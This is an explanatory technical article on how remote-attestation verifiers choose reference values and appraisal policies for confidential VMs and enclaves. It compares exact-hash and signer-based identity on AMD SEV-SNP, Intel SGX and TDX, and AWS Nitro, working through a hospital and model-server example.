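# Reference values and appraisal policies: deciding which measurements to accept in remote attestation

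## What a verifier checks and what it must know beforehand

In remote attestation, one computer gives another signed evidence of the hardware, firmware and software it is running. It is mainly used to check machines that belong to someone else. Recent server processors from AMD and Intel can run a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects from the host and the cloud operator, and they can produce a signed report of how that VM started. A data owner can check the report before sending anything to the machine. Software does the cryptographic part of this check almost instantly, but people need time to decide which reported states to accept, because the report doesn't specify which states are acceptable.

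### A valid signature over 48 unexplained bytes

SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for confidential VMs. In the specification AMD published in January 2025, the attestation report is 1,184 bytes long, and its signature covers the first 672. The signed fields include an identifier for the chip, the platform's firmware version, 64 bytes that the VM can fill with any data, and a 48-byte field named MEASUREMENT.

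Those 48 bytes are a hash, the short, fixed-length output of a function that accepts input of any length. Changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody can feasibly work back from the output to the input. A measurement is a hash of code, data or configuration that hardware or firmware has recorded for later reporting. The measurement in AMD's report is the launch measurement. It covers the VM's initial memory, and the processor finalizes it before the VM runs its first instruction.

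AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* describes the usual check. The customer builds a small tool, requests a report, obtains the certificates, and verifies that a chain of signatures links AMD's root key to the key that signed the report. The procedure ends when the tool confirms the last signature. According to the guide, the customer can use the launch measurement to validate the initial boot code, but the guide gives no measurement to compare it with.

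At this point the customer knows that a genuine AMD processor produced the report and that nobody altered it on the way. But suppose an attacker controls the host and starts the VM with modified firmware. The processor still hashes the memory and signs the result correctly, and the tool's output is the same as before. Only the 48-byte measurement differs, and it looks random in both cases, so the customer can't detect the change unless someone has told them which value to expect.

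Google's open-source checker for these reports, *SEV Guest*, has two separate libraries. The "verify" library checks signatures and certificates, and the "validate" library checks everything else against a policy. AMD's root certificates are built into "verify", so it works as delivered. The "validate" library has no default measurement, since only the user can know what should be running. The measurement check is also optional, so if the user leaves out the expected value, "validate" accepts any measurement without reporting an error.

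Poll and Meyer asked in a 2024 conference talk, *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, where the expected value should come from. They answered that a third party often supplies it and that no one else has a way to audit its origin.

### The parties and what each one supplies

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published in January 2023 by the IETF, which standardises internet protocols. The machine under examination produces *evidence*, a set of claims about its own state, such as AMD's signed report. A *verifier* is the party or program that compares this evidence with expected values. The *relying party* acts on the verifier's result, for instance by sending data or releasing a key. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

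Besides the evidence, the verifier needs three inputs:

- A *reference value* is the expected measurement or version with which the verifier compares the reported one. Older documents speak of "golden measurements" or "known-good values".
- An *endorsement* is a signed statement by a manufacturer, cloud or other party about a device, firmware or measurement. AMD's certificate for a chip's signing key is the standard case.
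- The *appraisal policy* is the set of rules that turns evidence, reference values and endorsements into acceptance or refusal.

Endorsements and reference values are easy to confuse, partly because one document can contain both. An endorsement typically covers something the machine cannot credibly report about itself, such as whether its signing key is inside an AMD chip. A reference value is the expected value for something the machine reports. When a cloud provider signs a list of the launch measurements its firmware should produce, the signed file is an endorsement and the hashes in it serve as reference values. The IETF allows this when one organisation provides both.

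A manufacturer's endorsement also applies to every chip of its kind, wherever the chip is. The IETF gives the example of an enterprise that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. If a policy depends on who owns the machine, the verifier has to check something more specific than the processor's brand.

Evidence and reference values also differ in structure. *RATS Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), a draft that updates the IETF architecture, describes the "actual state" of a machine as one value for each claim at one moment, and the "reference state" as a set of possible values for each claim. A service halfway through an upgrade is running two good builds, and both belong in the set. The set that a policy accepts at a given time is its allow-list. A reference set can also include values that the policy rejects, such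 as the hash of a build with a known flaw.

The same draft gives the verifier's owner authority over the policy for evidence, though a chipmaker or software vendor may suggest how to do a comparison. In what IETF calls the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, who forwards it to a verifier of its own choosing. In the passport model, the machine first gets a result from a verifier and then presents it to the relying party, so both sides need to agree on a verifier beforehand, as Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* points out. A relying party that accepts someone else's verifier also accepts the allow-list that verifier uses, unless the result is detailed enough for a second check.

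### Equality for hashes, minimums for versions

A verifier can only check whether a reported hash matches a known value, because the difference between two hashes doesn't show how much the builds differ or whether the change is harmful. Correcting a typo changes the hash as completely as adding a backdoor does. A match identifies one exact input, but the verifier refuses every legitimate update until someone adds the new hash to the known values.

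Version numbers do have an order, so a policy can require a minimum rather than an exact match. It can apply this test to the security version number (SVN), a counter that firmware makers commonly maintain and raise when they ship a security fix. In an example from the documentation of enclaive, a confidential computing vendor, Azure and Google Cloud reported AMD microcode version 219 at a time when AWS reported 220. A policy requiring at least 219 would have accepted all three, whereas one requiring exactly 219 would have rejected AWS for having newer microcode.

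The hypervisor, which the cloud provider controls, sets the firmware version that appears in an AMD attestation report. But according to AMD, the processor's firmware ensures that this reported version is never higher than the installed one. A dishonest host therefore cannot pass a minimum-version check by making a platform look newer than it is. It can make the platform look older, but that would not help it pass.

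The version here consists of several numbers. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* lists four: those of the security processor's boot loader and operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware, and the microcode. If the minimums are m₁ to m₄ and the reported versions are v₁ to v₄, the platform passes only when vᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every i, so a newer boot loader does not make up for old microcode. Two platforms can each be ahead of the other in some component, in which case neither is newer overall. Intel publishes a label for the overall result, called the TCB status. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold.

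The two tests also differ in whom the relying party must trust. With an equality check, someone on the relying party's side has approved the specific build, or at least could have examined it. A minimum also accepts future versions that nobody outside the maker has seen. A policy of "at least 219" approves version 230 in advance, on the assumption that AMD will not ship something worse under a higher number. This requires little extra trust for processor firmware, because a relying party that distrusts AMD has no reason to use AMD's report. It would require much more if the software were an inference server from a small company.

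Real policies combine both tests. The policy format in Google's *check.proto* has one field for a 48-byte measurement and others for a minimum platform version and a minimum SVN for the guest. Policies also include checks of neither kind, such as a limit on which of the report's permission bits may be on. One of these bits allows debugging of the VM, and checking it matters as much as checking the hash, since a host with debugging rights can read the VM's memory whatever code it started with. The verifier generates one expected value itself, a fresh random number that it sends to the VM. The VM places the number in the 64 bytes of the report that it can fill, and the verifier looks for it in the signed report to rule out a replay of an old one.

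### A hospital and a model server

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patient records. Another company runs the model server in a confidential VM rented from a cloud provider. The host has an AMD processor, and one NVIDIA GPU is assigned to the VM. This configuration is ordinary. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes describe a mode that gives each confidential VM one GPU and encrypts the data passing between them. The hospital is the relying party. It is willing to trust AMD and NVIDIA to have built working hardware, but it does not want staff at the cloud provider or the company running the server to be able to read the records.

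The hospital receives one set of evidence from the processor and another from the GPU, and the two may go to different verifiers. In Intel's equivalent arrangement, an Intel service checks the processor's evidence, and a separate NVIDIA service compares the GPU's evidence with values that NVIDIA publishes. Neither set describes the whole machine. The table divides the machine into layers, each with its own source of expected values.

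| Layer | Who can supply the expected value | Usual comparison | Roughly how often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware and microcode | AMD; the cloud decides when to install updates | Minimum version | A few times a year, at short notice after a vulnerability |
| Guest firmware | The cloud provider, or the company if the cloud lets it bring its own build | Equality with a hash | A few times a year, on the cloud's schedule |
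| Kernel, initial file system and command line | The company, which builds the VM image | Equality with a hash | About monthly |
| Container images, including the inference server | The company, or the publisher of the inference software | Equality with a hash | Every few weeks |
| GPU firmware and driver | NVIDIA | Equality with published hashes, often with a minimum version | Driver every month or two, firmware less often |
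| Model weights | The model's developer | Equality with a hash | Every few months, with a new model |
| Settings | The company, by agreement with the hospital | Equality, or a permitted range | At any time |

The last column is approximate and practice varies widely between operators, but public release notes support parts of it. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes*, which cover a ready-made guest image for confidential workloads, list at least four new images in the first months of 2025. For the processor layer, Google Cloud reported a firmware update in October 2025 and a vulnerability in Intel's TDX firmware in February 2026. The October update also moved AMD's reports from format version 3 to version 4, and Google warned that software written for version 3 might break. A verifier can therefore start refusing good machines even when all its expected values are still correct.

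*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) says that the values in the second column should ideally come from the party that knows each component best. NVIDIA comes close to this for its own layer. According to the *Introduction* to its reference-value service, NVIDIA generates the values when it builds each driver and each version of the GPU's firmware, then publishes them in signed manifests.

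The company running the server knows the most about the kernel, the containers and the settings, so the ideal of getting reference values from the best-informed party becomes uncomfortable. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has the model provider build the VM image and also write the policy for appraising it. That is sensible when the secret is the provider's own model, but the hospital's secret is its patient records, and the company is one of the parties it wants to keep out. If the hospital asks the company for the right hash, a match will show that the company is running the build it named and that the cloud has not substituted another, but not what the build does with a patient record.

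The layers also reach the evidence by different routes. AMD's launch measurement covers only what is in memory at the start, which on Google Cloud means the guest firmware. Google Cloud records the boot loader, kernel and later software of an AMD machine in a virtual security chip that its own hypervisor manages, so for those layers the hospital would be trusting Google's software as well as AMD's hardware. Intel's TDX keeps such later measurements in runtime measurement registers, outside the cloud's control. Software can never overwrite a register of this kind, only extend it:

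new value = hash(old value ‖ hash(new data))

Here ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every item and on the order of loading, so one kernel update changes it completely. Google advises against basing policy on such values where more stable ones are available. Alternatively, the machine can send a log of the individual items. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log, checks that the result matches the signed value, and then judges each item separately. The evidence includes weights and settings only if a program the hospital has already accepted measures them before use.

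Some updates affect two rows of the table at once. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes the company's design for confidential containers, in which the GPU driver runs inside the VM and the host has none. A new driver therefore changes the hash of the VM's software and requires a different NVIDIA manifest. If the hospital updates only one of the two lists, it will reject a server it should accept.

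### The order of the work

For each row, the hospital first chooses whether to pin one exact build or accept anything a particular signer has approved. This choice determines which reference values it needs. It then obtains those values from somewhere other than the machine it is checking, since a compromised server can report a hash and also supply a matching reference value. Patch levels need separate judgement, because a minimum that was adequate in January may admit a known vulnerability in March.

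Once the hospital has the reference values and minimums, it can write the policy and release records, or the key that decrypts them, only when the policy is satisfied. The hospital should test that the policy rejects bad evidence as well as accepts good evidence. In NVIDIA's template, operators try a modified guest image, a GPU that is not in confidential mode, and expired certificates or other supporting data, and confirm that each attempt fails.

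The hospital must then keep its reference values up to date. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lists new drivers, kernels, guest images, inference servers and model files as changes that alter the evidence or the release policy. It tells operators to update the reference values for firmware and drivers before releasing production keys, and to keep the old values for guest images and inference servers alongside the new ones in case they need to roll back. But while an old value stays on the allow-list, the hospital will also accept the old build from an attacker who has found a flaw in it.

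## Choosing between an exact build and a trusted signer

For each layer of the machine, the hospital can define acceptable software in two ways. With exact identity, it accepts only one hash or a short list of hashes. With signer identity, it accepts any build signed with a given key, normally provided the build also has the right product number and a minimum SVN. Signer identity requires the hospital to trust the organisation that holds the key, because the policy also covers builds that organisation signs in the future.

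### How each platform reports the two identities

Intel SGX reports both identities in all its evidence. SGX is older than confidential VMs and protects part of a program, called an enclave, rather than a whole VM. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) defines the exact identity, MRENCLAVE, as a SHA-256 hash of a log that the processor keeps while it builds the enclave. The log covers each memory page's contents, position and security flags. The signer identity, MRSIGNER, is a hash of the signer's public key.

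The signer ships each enclave with a certificate that contains the expected MRENCLAVE, a product number, an SVN and the signer's public key. At launch, the processor checks the certificate's signature with that key, then compares the expected MRENCLAVE with the one it has measured. If the two match, it starts the enclave, stores the hash of the key in MRSIGNER, and records the product number and SVN.

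The processor doesn't check whose key signed an enclave. Intel's developer guide for SGX warns that anyone can modify an enclave and sign it again with their own key, and that the modified enclave will launch normally. Its MRSIGNER will be different, so the verifier has to check that value before relying on the product number or SVN, both of which an attacker can set to anything.

The signer therefore still approves exact hashes, one certificate at a time. When the relying party checks the signer's identity instead of an exact build, the signer keeps the list of approved hashes, and the relying party may never see it.

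AMD's equivalent is an optional "identity block" that the hypervisor supplies at launch, according to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025). The block contains the expected launch measurement, the VM's permission bits, some identifying information and the owner's signature. The processor's firmware checks that the signature is valid and that the expected measurement and permission bits match those of the VM it is about to start. It doesn't check the identifying information but stores it for later attestation reports, which also identify the signing key. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024) sets out how to write reference values for these fields, including a digest of the key that signed the block, a digest of a second key that may have certified the first, and a guest SVN that a policy can match exactly or treat as a minimum.

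AWS Nitro Enclaves are small VMs that AWS's hypervisor isolates from a customer's ordinary instance. The hypervisor signs the evidence, so the relying party has to trust AWS. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six registers, none of which holds a version number. PCR0 holds a hash of the enclave's image file, PCR1 covers the kernel, PCR2 covers the application, and PCR8 holds a hash of the certificate used to sign the image. Because PCR8 covers the certificate rather than the key, renewing the certificate changes the value even if the key stays the same.

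Intel TDX does not report a hardware-verified signer for a guest. It reports the launch measurement (MRTD) and the four runtime measurement registers. It also reports MR_CONFIG_ID, which the host sets at launch and cannot change afterwards. The host could put the hash of a public key there, but the hash would have no effect unless software inside the VM read and enforced it. A relying party that wants signer identity on TDX can instead accept a signed file of measurements, or pin the exact hash of a small loader that checks signatures on everything it loads.

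| Platform | Exact identity | Signer identity | Version number for application code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | MRENCLAVE | MRSIGNER, with a product number | SVN, 16 bits |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Launch measurement | Digest of the key that signed the identity block, or of the key that certified it | Guest SVN, from the identity block |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | PCR0, or PCR1 and PCR2 for parts of the image | PCR8 | None |
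| Intel TDX | MRTD and the runtime registers | None; software has to provide it | None |

### Silent changes and stolen keys

If the hospital pins an exact hash, nobody, including the company that wrote the code, can change it without the verifier noticing. If it pins the company's signing key, the company can later sign a build that copies patient records to its own storage, and the verifier will accept it. Since the company is one of the parties the hospital wants to keep out, pinning its key gives almost no protection here, although it would still stop the cloud provider from substituting its own software.

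The value of an exact hash depends on whether anyone outside the company can connect it to readable source code. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch et al., 2026) examined 115 applications for SGX, TDX and AMD's SEV. The developers of 88 had not published both the source code and a measurement or binary to compare a rebuild with. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27 and got the expected measurement for ten, three of which needed information that wasn't public. For the remaining 105 applications (91%), an outsider who pins the hash learns that the build is the same as last week's, but not what is in it. That is still more than signer identity offers, because the outsider finds out when the code changes.

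A stolen signing key is useless against a policy that pins hashes, unless the thief can also add a hash to the allow-list. Intel describes two attacks that work when the policy trusts the signer instead. The thief can write a malicious enclave that passes as a legitimate one, and can then use it to read data that the real enclave has stored. A minimum SVN doesn't help, because the thief can set the SVN to 65,535, the highest 16-bit value.

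If a signing key is stolen, the owner has to generate a new one, sign the current builds again and get every relying party to change its policy. Intel recommends keeping the release key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without revealing the key, and using a separate key for test builds. AMD's second key can make recovery easier, because the owner can keep it offline and use it to certify a replacement signing key. Relying parties can reject the stolen key by its digest.

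### Updates and stored secrets

Under exact identity, every relying party must change its policy for each release. The hospital's table had new container images every few weeks, so a company with fifty such customers would need fifty allow-lists updated each time. Under signer identity, relying parties can leave their policies unchanged. AWS gives this as a reason to use PCR8, since a condition on the signing certificate still holds after the image changes.

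Updates also affect data that the software has saved. An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so anything it wants to keep has to be encrypted and stored outside. Sealing means encrypting such data with a key that the hardware derives from the identity of the software asking for it. On SGX, the enclave chooses which identity goes into the key:

- If it seals to MRENCLAVE, only the identical build can open the data. The next version gets a different key.
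- If it seals to MRSIGNER, the key depends on the signer, the product number and an SVN. Later versions from the same signer can open the data.

Intel (2016) made the signer the default in the simpler of its two sealing functions, so developers who don't choose get that option. Anati and colleagues describe a case for sealing to the exact build, even though it looks impractical. If the stored data is a login credential and the old build turns out to have a flaw, the service provider will want to revoke the credential and issue another, so it's better that the new build cannot recover the old credential.

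Windows has intermediate options for its own enclaves. Microsoft's *ENCLAVE_SEALING_IDENTITY_POLICY* lists five options, ranging from exactly the same code to the same author, with the same image and the same product family in between.

An AMD guest can also request derived keys from the processor, and *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, lists sealing as one use for them. AMD's firmware always mixes some information about the guest into the key, and the guest can choose to add more. If it adds its launch measurement, only the same build can derive the key again. The key can also be specific to one machine, as SGX's sealing keys always are, in which case even the right software cannot decrypt the data on another server.

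On Nitro, an enclave can keep its secrets encrypted under a key held in AWS's key management service. The enclave sends its signed evidence with each decryption request, and the service encrypts the response to a public key in that evidence, so only the enclave can read it. The key's policy determines whether the enclave's next version can decrypt existing secrets. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes a condition that matches PCR0 and another that matches any chosen register. A PCR0 condition blocks the next version until an administrator adds its hash, while a PCR8 condition allows it immediately, along with any older image signed with the same certificate.

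### A rollback with SVNs 4, 5 and 6

Suppose the company's inference server runs in an SGX enclave and the hospital has agreed to identify the enclave by its signer. The build had SVN 4 when the service began, so the hospital's policy requires a signature from the company's key, the right product number and an SVN of at least 4. The company later ships a build with SVN 5. Then someone discovers that both builds let an attacker read the enclave's memory with a malformed request, and the company releases a corrected build with SVN 6.

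The hospital isn't safe yet, because anyone who controls the host can keep a copy of build 5 and start it in place of build 6. Build 5's signature is still valid, and the processor correctly reports SVN 5. Since 5 is more than 4, the verifier accepts it, the hospital sends its records, and the attacker uses the flaw to read them.

| Minimum in the policy | Build 4 (flawed) | Build 5 (flawed) | Build 6 (corrected) |
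|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 5 | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| 6 | Refused | Refused | Accepted |

The verifier will keep accepting the flawed build until the hospital raises the minimum to 6. Raising it before the company has upgraded every server will make the verifier reject uncompromised servers that still run build 5, but waiting gives attackers time to exploit the flaw, which the release of the fix may have made public.

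Raising the minimum doesn't protect data that is already sealed. According to Intel's processor manual, an enclave can obtain sealing keys for its own SVN and for any lower one. Build 6 can therefore open what build 5 saved, and build 5 cannot open what build 6 saves under its own SVN. But if the host has kept the files that build 5 sealed, it can start build 5 again on the same machine and open them, because the hospital's policy doesn't affect which keys the processor derives. The company should treat every secret sealed under SVN 5 or lower as exposed and replace it, even if build 6 has re-encrypted it.

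The scheme also depends on the signer numbering builds correctly. Intel tells authors to keep the same SVN when a release fixes only ordinary bugs. If the company fixes the flaw without realising that it affects security, the corrected build will also have SVN 5, and no minimum SVN can exclude the flawed build while accepting the corrected one. The company would have to issue another build with a higher SVN.

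The hospital faces the same decision about timing with an allow-list of exact hashes, since the old hash works until someone removes it. But a list can make finer distinctions than a minimum version. If the flaw had first appeared in build 5, the hospital could accept builds 4 and 6 and refuse 5. Nitro has no version number, so a policy based only on PCR8 can't exclude a single old image. AWS says that an image whose signing certificate has expired will no longer start, so short-lived certificates limit the problem, but the policy then has to change with each new certificate.

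### Two services that each need the other's hash

Exact identity becomes circular when two services have to check each other. Suppose the hospital adds a second enclave that removes names from records before the model server sees them. This redaction service must verify that it is sending records to the right model server, and the model server must verify that its input comes from the right redaction service. If each one's code contains the other's hash, neither hash can be computed first.

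But the hash of the redaction service then depends on the hash of the model server, which depends on the hash of the redaction service. If a and b are the two hashes and H is the hash function, the developers need

a = H(redaction code, b) and b = H(model server code, a)

When two programs each contain the other's hash, correcting one hash makes the other wrong. Finding a matching pair by trial would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts with a 256-bit hash. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) surveys existing workarounds, most of which keep the hashes out of the measured code.

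One option is to use a list kept by a third party. An AWS guide proposes a "notary" service whose database holds every measurement that enough authorised people have approved, and enclaves look each other up in that database. Apache Teaclave, an open-source project for SGX, avoids the online service by building only the auditors' public keys into each enclave, which then loads a list the auditors have signed. Checking the signer's identity works for the same reason, since the signer's public key doesn't change when the code does. In all these cases, whoever controls the database or the keys can get any code accepted.

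Other methods avoid a trusted third party. The launcher can put the peer's hash in a field that appears in the evidence but not in the measurement, such as MR_CONFIG_ID on TDX. Alternatively, the developers can build one image containing both services and choose the role at launch. Each copy then carries the code for both roles and checks that its peer's measurement equals its own.

Imamura's own solution, published in August 2026, lets each service work out the other's hash while running. It uses a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Suppose we specify what a program should do, and the specification refers to the program's own source code. The theorem guarantees that some program meets the specification, and its proof shows how to write it. A later version covers several programs that refer to one another. If e₁ and e₂ are the source codes and f₁ and f₂ the intended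 behaviours, it finds a pair for which

running e₁ does f₁(e₁, e₂) and running e₂ does f₂(e₁, e₂)

In practice, a tool puts the same block of data, containing templates for both programs, into each program. Each program also has a short function that can assemble either one's full source from the block. Neither program contains a hash, so there are no hashes to keep correcting. The redaction service assembles the model server's source, builds it and measures the result. The build has to be reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives identical output, or the calculated hash will be wrong.

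Imamura built a prototype with two Nitro enclaves. Each enclave assembled the other's build definition, rebuilt the other's image inside itself and derived the expected PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2, which matched the values recorded when the real images were built. This took about 6.8 seconds, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for hashing the source alone. The enclaves didn't exchange or check signed evidence, so neither attested the other. A separate prototype with two Python scripts did complete a mutual exchange, but it used software emulators instead of security chips, and each script measured itself. Neither prototype shows two services authenticating each other with hardware-backed evidence.

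An inference server would be much harder to rebuild this way. The Nitro enclaves did nothing except rebuild each other, and Imamura expects the time and memory needed to grow with the software. Another protected machine could run the build beforehand and sign a proof linking the source to the measurement, but the services would then have to trust that machine's hardware too. Each program also contains the full source of its peer, which a company with proprietary code may not allow. When two services refer to each other, changing either one changes both hashes, so they have to be redeployed together. The hospital is outside the pair, so it still needs a reference value from somewhere before it can trust either service.

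### Mixed designs

A signed list of exact hashes combines much of the convenience of signer identity with some of the control of exact identity. The hospital pins the public key of whoever maintains the list, perhaps an independent auditor, and its verifier downloads the current version. Updates don't require a policy change, but every approved build is visible, and the hospital can hold back a new entry until someone has reviewed it. The list needs a version number or expiry date. Otherwise, an attacker could present last year's list, still validly signed, and bring back a hash the auditor had removed. A dishonest auditor could also show different lists to different customers, which is one reason to publish them in a transparency log.

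A policy can require both an allow-listed hash and a trusted signature, so stealing the signing key or tampering with the allow-list is not enough on its own. Containment Chamber's *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal*, the documentation of a small project for Nitro enclaves, includes an example policy that accepts the current and previous image hashes and also requires a particular PCR8 value. Such rules can easily conflict. The example also accepts only one value for PCR2, the application's hash, and AWS requires all the conditions to hold. If the application changed between the two images, the previous one will fail, and the operator will find out when trying to roll back.

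Relying on signer identity makes most sense when the relying party is also the signer, or has to trust the signer anyway. The company running the model server could reasonably release its model weights to anything signed with its own key, provided it guards the key and raises the minimum SVN promptly. The hospital can rely on AMD's and NVIDIA's signatures for their firmware because it already depends on their hardware.

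For the code that handles patient records, the hospital should require exact hashes, or a list signed by someone independent of the company. If it keeps the list itself, it will have to approve a new container image every few weeks, and its staff will lose access to the model whenever the company upgrades before the hospital has approved the new image.

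## Computing the expected launch measurement of a confidential VM

To approve a new image before the company switches to it, the hospital needs the measurement before any server has reported one. It can calculate the value on an ordinary computer, because the processor hashes only a few files and a description of the virtual machine, all of which the hospital can also obtain. The hospital then doesn't have to copy the value from a running server, which may already be compromised.

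### What goes into AMD's measurement

virtee's *sev-snp-measure*, an open-source command-line tool, repeats the calculation that an AMD processor does at launch. It starts with the guest firmware, usually a build of the open-source OVMF. It can then add the kernel, the kernel's command line and the initial file system, a small set of files that the kernel unpacks into memory so that it can find and open the real disk. It finishes with the starting state of each virtual processor.

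The kernel isn't yet in the VM's memory when the processor takes the measurement. *SNPGuard* (Wilke and Scopelliti, 2024) describes the usual solution. Before launch, the hypervisor hashes the kernel, initial file system and command line, and writes the three hashes into a reserved area of the firmware. The processor then measures the firmware, including the hashes. When the firmware later loads the kernel, it hashes all three items again and stops if any hash differs.

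The hypervisor can safely do the hashing even though it belongs to the cloud provider. If it writes the hash of a malicious kernel, the launch measurement changes, and if it writes the right hash but supplies a malicious kernel, the firmware stops the boot.

This only works if the firmware makes the check, and OVMF's default build doesn't. Ubuntu's *Confidential Computing with AMD* uses a special build, OVMF.amdsev.fd. The operator also has to turn on the kernel-hashes option and pass the kernel directly to QEMU, the open-source program that runs the VM. NVFlare's *CVM Base Image and Binary Building*, a guide to preparing confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs, requires the same firmware file.

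The processor state belongs in the measurement because its registers determine which instruction runs first. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, each virtual processor's state goes into the hash separately, in order, so a machine with four processors has a different measurement from one with eight. Under QEMU, one register also contains a signature for the processor model.

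Another part of this state is a number in which each bit represents a guest feature. Before Linux 6.6 the value was always 0x1, meaning that only SEV-SNP itself was on. Later kernels also turn on DebugSwap by default, which adds 0x20 and makes the value 0x21. A cloud provider can therefore change the measurement of an unchanged image by upgrading the host's kernel. The tool's help text still gives 0x1 as the default, so it's safest to specify the value every time.

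| Change | Option in sev-snp-measure | Effect on the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Another firmware build | `--ovmf` | Changes |
| One byte of the kernel or initial file system | `--kernel`, `--initrd` | Changes if kernel hashing is on |
| One extra space in the command line | `--append` | Changes if kernel hashing is on |
| Eight virtual processors instead of four | `--vcpus` | Changes |
| Another processor model | `--vcpu-type` | Changes under QEMU if the signature differs |
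| Guest features 0x21 instead of 0x1 | `--guest-features` | Changes |
| Amazon EC2 instead of QEMU | `--vmm-type` | Changes |
| More memory, or different files on the disk | None | No change |

*AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification*, a hosting provider's guide from June 2026, contains a complete example. Aleksander, its author, packs the kernel, initial file system and command line into one 77 MB file and downloads the provider's published firmware. He then runs the tool for one EPYC-Milan virtual processor. The result begins 9f04aac4, and all 48 bytes match the measurement in the running VM's report. The provider promises to email customers at least three days before it changes the firmware, which gives them time to calculate the new value.

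### Intel's launch register and runtime registers

Intel TDX divides the same information between several registers. MRTD, the launch register, covers the guest firmware. In the September TDX specification (Intel, 2025), the hypervisor builds the VM's memory page by page. Adding a page also adds its address to the hash, and a second command adds its contents, 256 bytes at a time. The hypervisor can skip the second command for a page that the guest will wipe. A final command closes the register, and nobody can add measured pages afterwards.

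To compute MRTD, a tool therefore has to reproduce the whole procedure, not just hash the firmware file. MRTD leaves out the pages that hold the virtual processors' state, so it is the same for four processors as for eight.

The four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start at zero, and software inside the VM fills them as the VM boots. virtee's *tdx-measure* predicts MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 for two ways of booting. In direct boot, the firmware starts the kernel itself. In indirect boot, the firmware first starts two small programs, shim and GRUB, which find and load the kernel.

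| Register | Direct boot | Indirect boot |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Guest firmware | Guest firmware |
| RTMR0 | Memory layout, device tables, Secure Boot settings and boot options | The same, plus a list of revoked boot loaders |
| RTMR1 | Kernel | Disk partition table, shim and GRUB |
| RTMR2 | Command line and initial file system | The same, plus keys enrolled by the machine's owner |
| RTMR3 | Free for the guest's own use | Free for the guest's own use |

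The assignment of measurements to RTMRs varies. Google Cloud, for example, records the kernel's measurement in RTMR2. TDX otherwise lacks a signer identity, but TDX modules with a newer optional feature can record a signer, a product number and an SVN from a signed structure that the guest presents while running.

### Extending a register and replaying the log

TDX extends its runtime registers with the hash function SHA-384:

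new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the new item)

This example uses two-digit hashes so that readers can follow the arithmetic by hand. The invented hash function adds 5 to a number and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The command line's hash is 12 and the initial file system's hash is 40.

| Step | Command line first | Initial file system first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 00 | 00 |
| First item | 0012 + 5 = 17, remainder **17** | 0040 + 5 = 45, remainder **45** |
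| Second item | 1740 + 5 = 1745, remainder **96** | 4512 + 5 = 4517, remainder **55** |

The same two items give 96 in one order and 55 in the other. This invented function makes it easy to find a different second item that also leads to 96, which is infeasible with SHA-384.

The firmware and later software record each item in an event log, with its hash, the register number and usually a description. To replay the log, the verifier starts at zero and extends its own copy of the register with each hash in turn. If an attacker has deleted the second entry from the example, the verifier gets 17 instead of the signed 96.

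The log doesn't need its own signature, because the signed register exposes any change to the hashes. The descriptions aren't protected this way, so an attacker can label a malicious kernel's hash "approved kernel" and the replay will still succeed. The verifier therefore has to compare the hashes with its reference values and ignore the labels.

Software may add entries to the log after the report is signed but before the log is read. *IMA Event Log*, part of the documentation for IMA, a Linux feature that measures files as the system uses them, describes a simple solution. The verifier replays entries until its result matches the signed value, and any remaining entries were added after signing.

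Replay is also the practical choice when the order of events varies. According to the documentation of *measured boot tools*, a set of programs for calculating expected values, nobody can predict the order in which a running system will start ordinary programs. If ten programs can start in any order, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible final values, but replay requires approving only ten hashes.

### From the firmware to the disk

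Without kernel hashing, AMD's launch measurement doesn't cover the kernel or anything after it, and the firmware loads them from a disk that the host controls. With Secure Boot, the firmware checks signatures first, but Kuznetsov (2025) notes in *A long way towards zero trust* that the measurement may not cover the list of trusted keys either, and didn't in the clouds of the time. A dishonest host could then add its own key to the list and boot its own kernel without changing the launch measurement. QEMU's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* therefore requires firmware that doesn't store settings such as this list between boots.

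The host can also influence a VM through setup data. Many general-purpose images include a program that fetches user accounts and login keys from the cloud at first start. If that program accepts a key from the host, someone at the cloud provider can log in to a VM whose measurement is correct. Kuznetsov prefers images that already contain the owner's keys and have no such program.

A *unified kernel image*, like the 77 MB file in Aleksander's guide, extends the coverage past the firmware by combining the kernel, the initial file system and the command line in one file. With kernel hashing on, AMD's measurement would cover these three parts even if they were separate files, so the main benefit in that case is that the hospital has only one file to keep and hash. The format matters more with Secure Boot, because signing only the kernel would leave the initial file system and command line open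 to change.

Neither approach necessarily covers the disk. The command line in Aleksander's guide names the disk volume that the kernel opens. The measurement covers that name, but the host can replace everything on the volume and keep the name.

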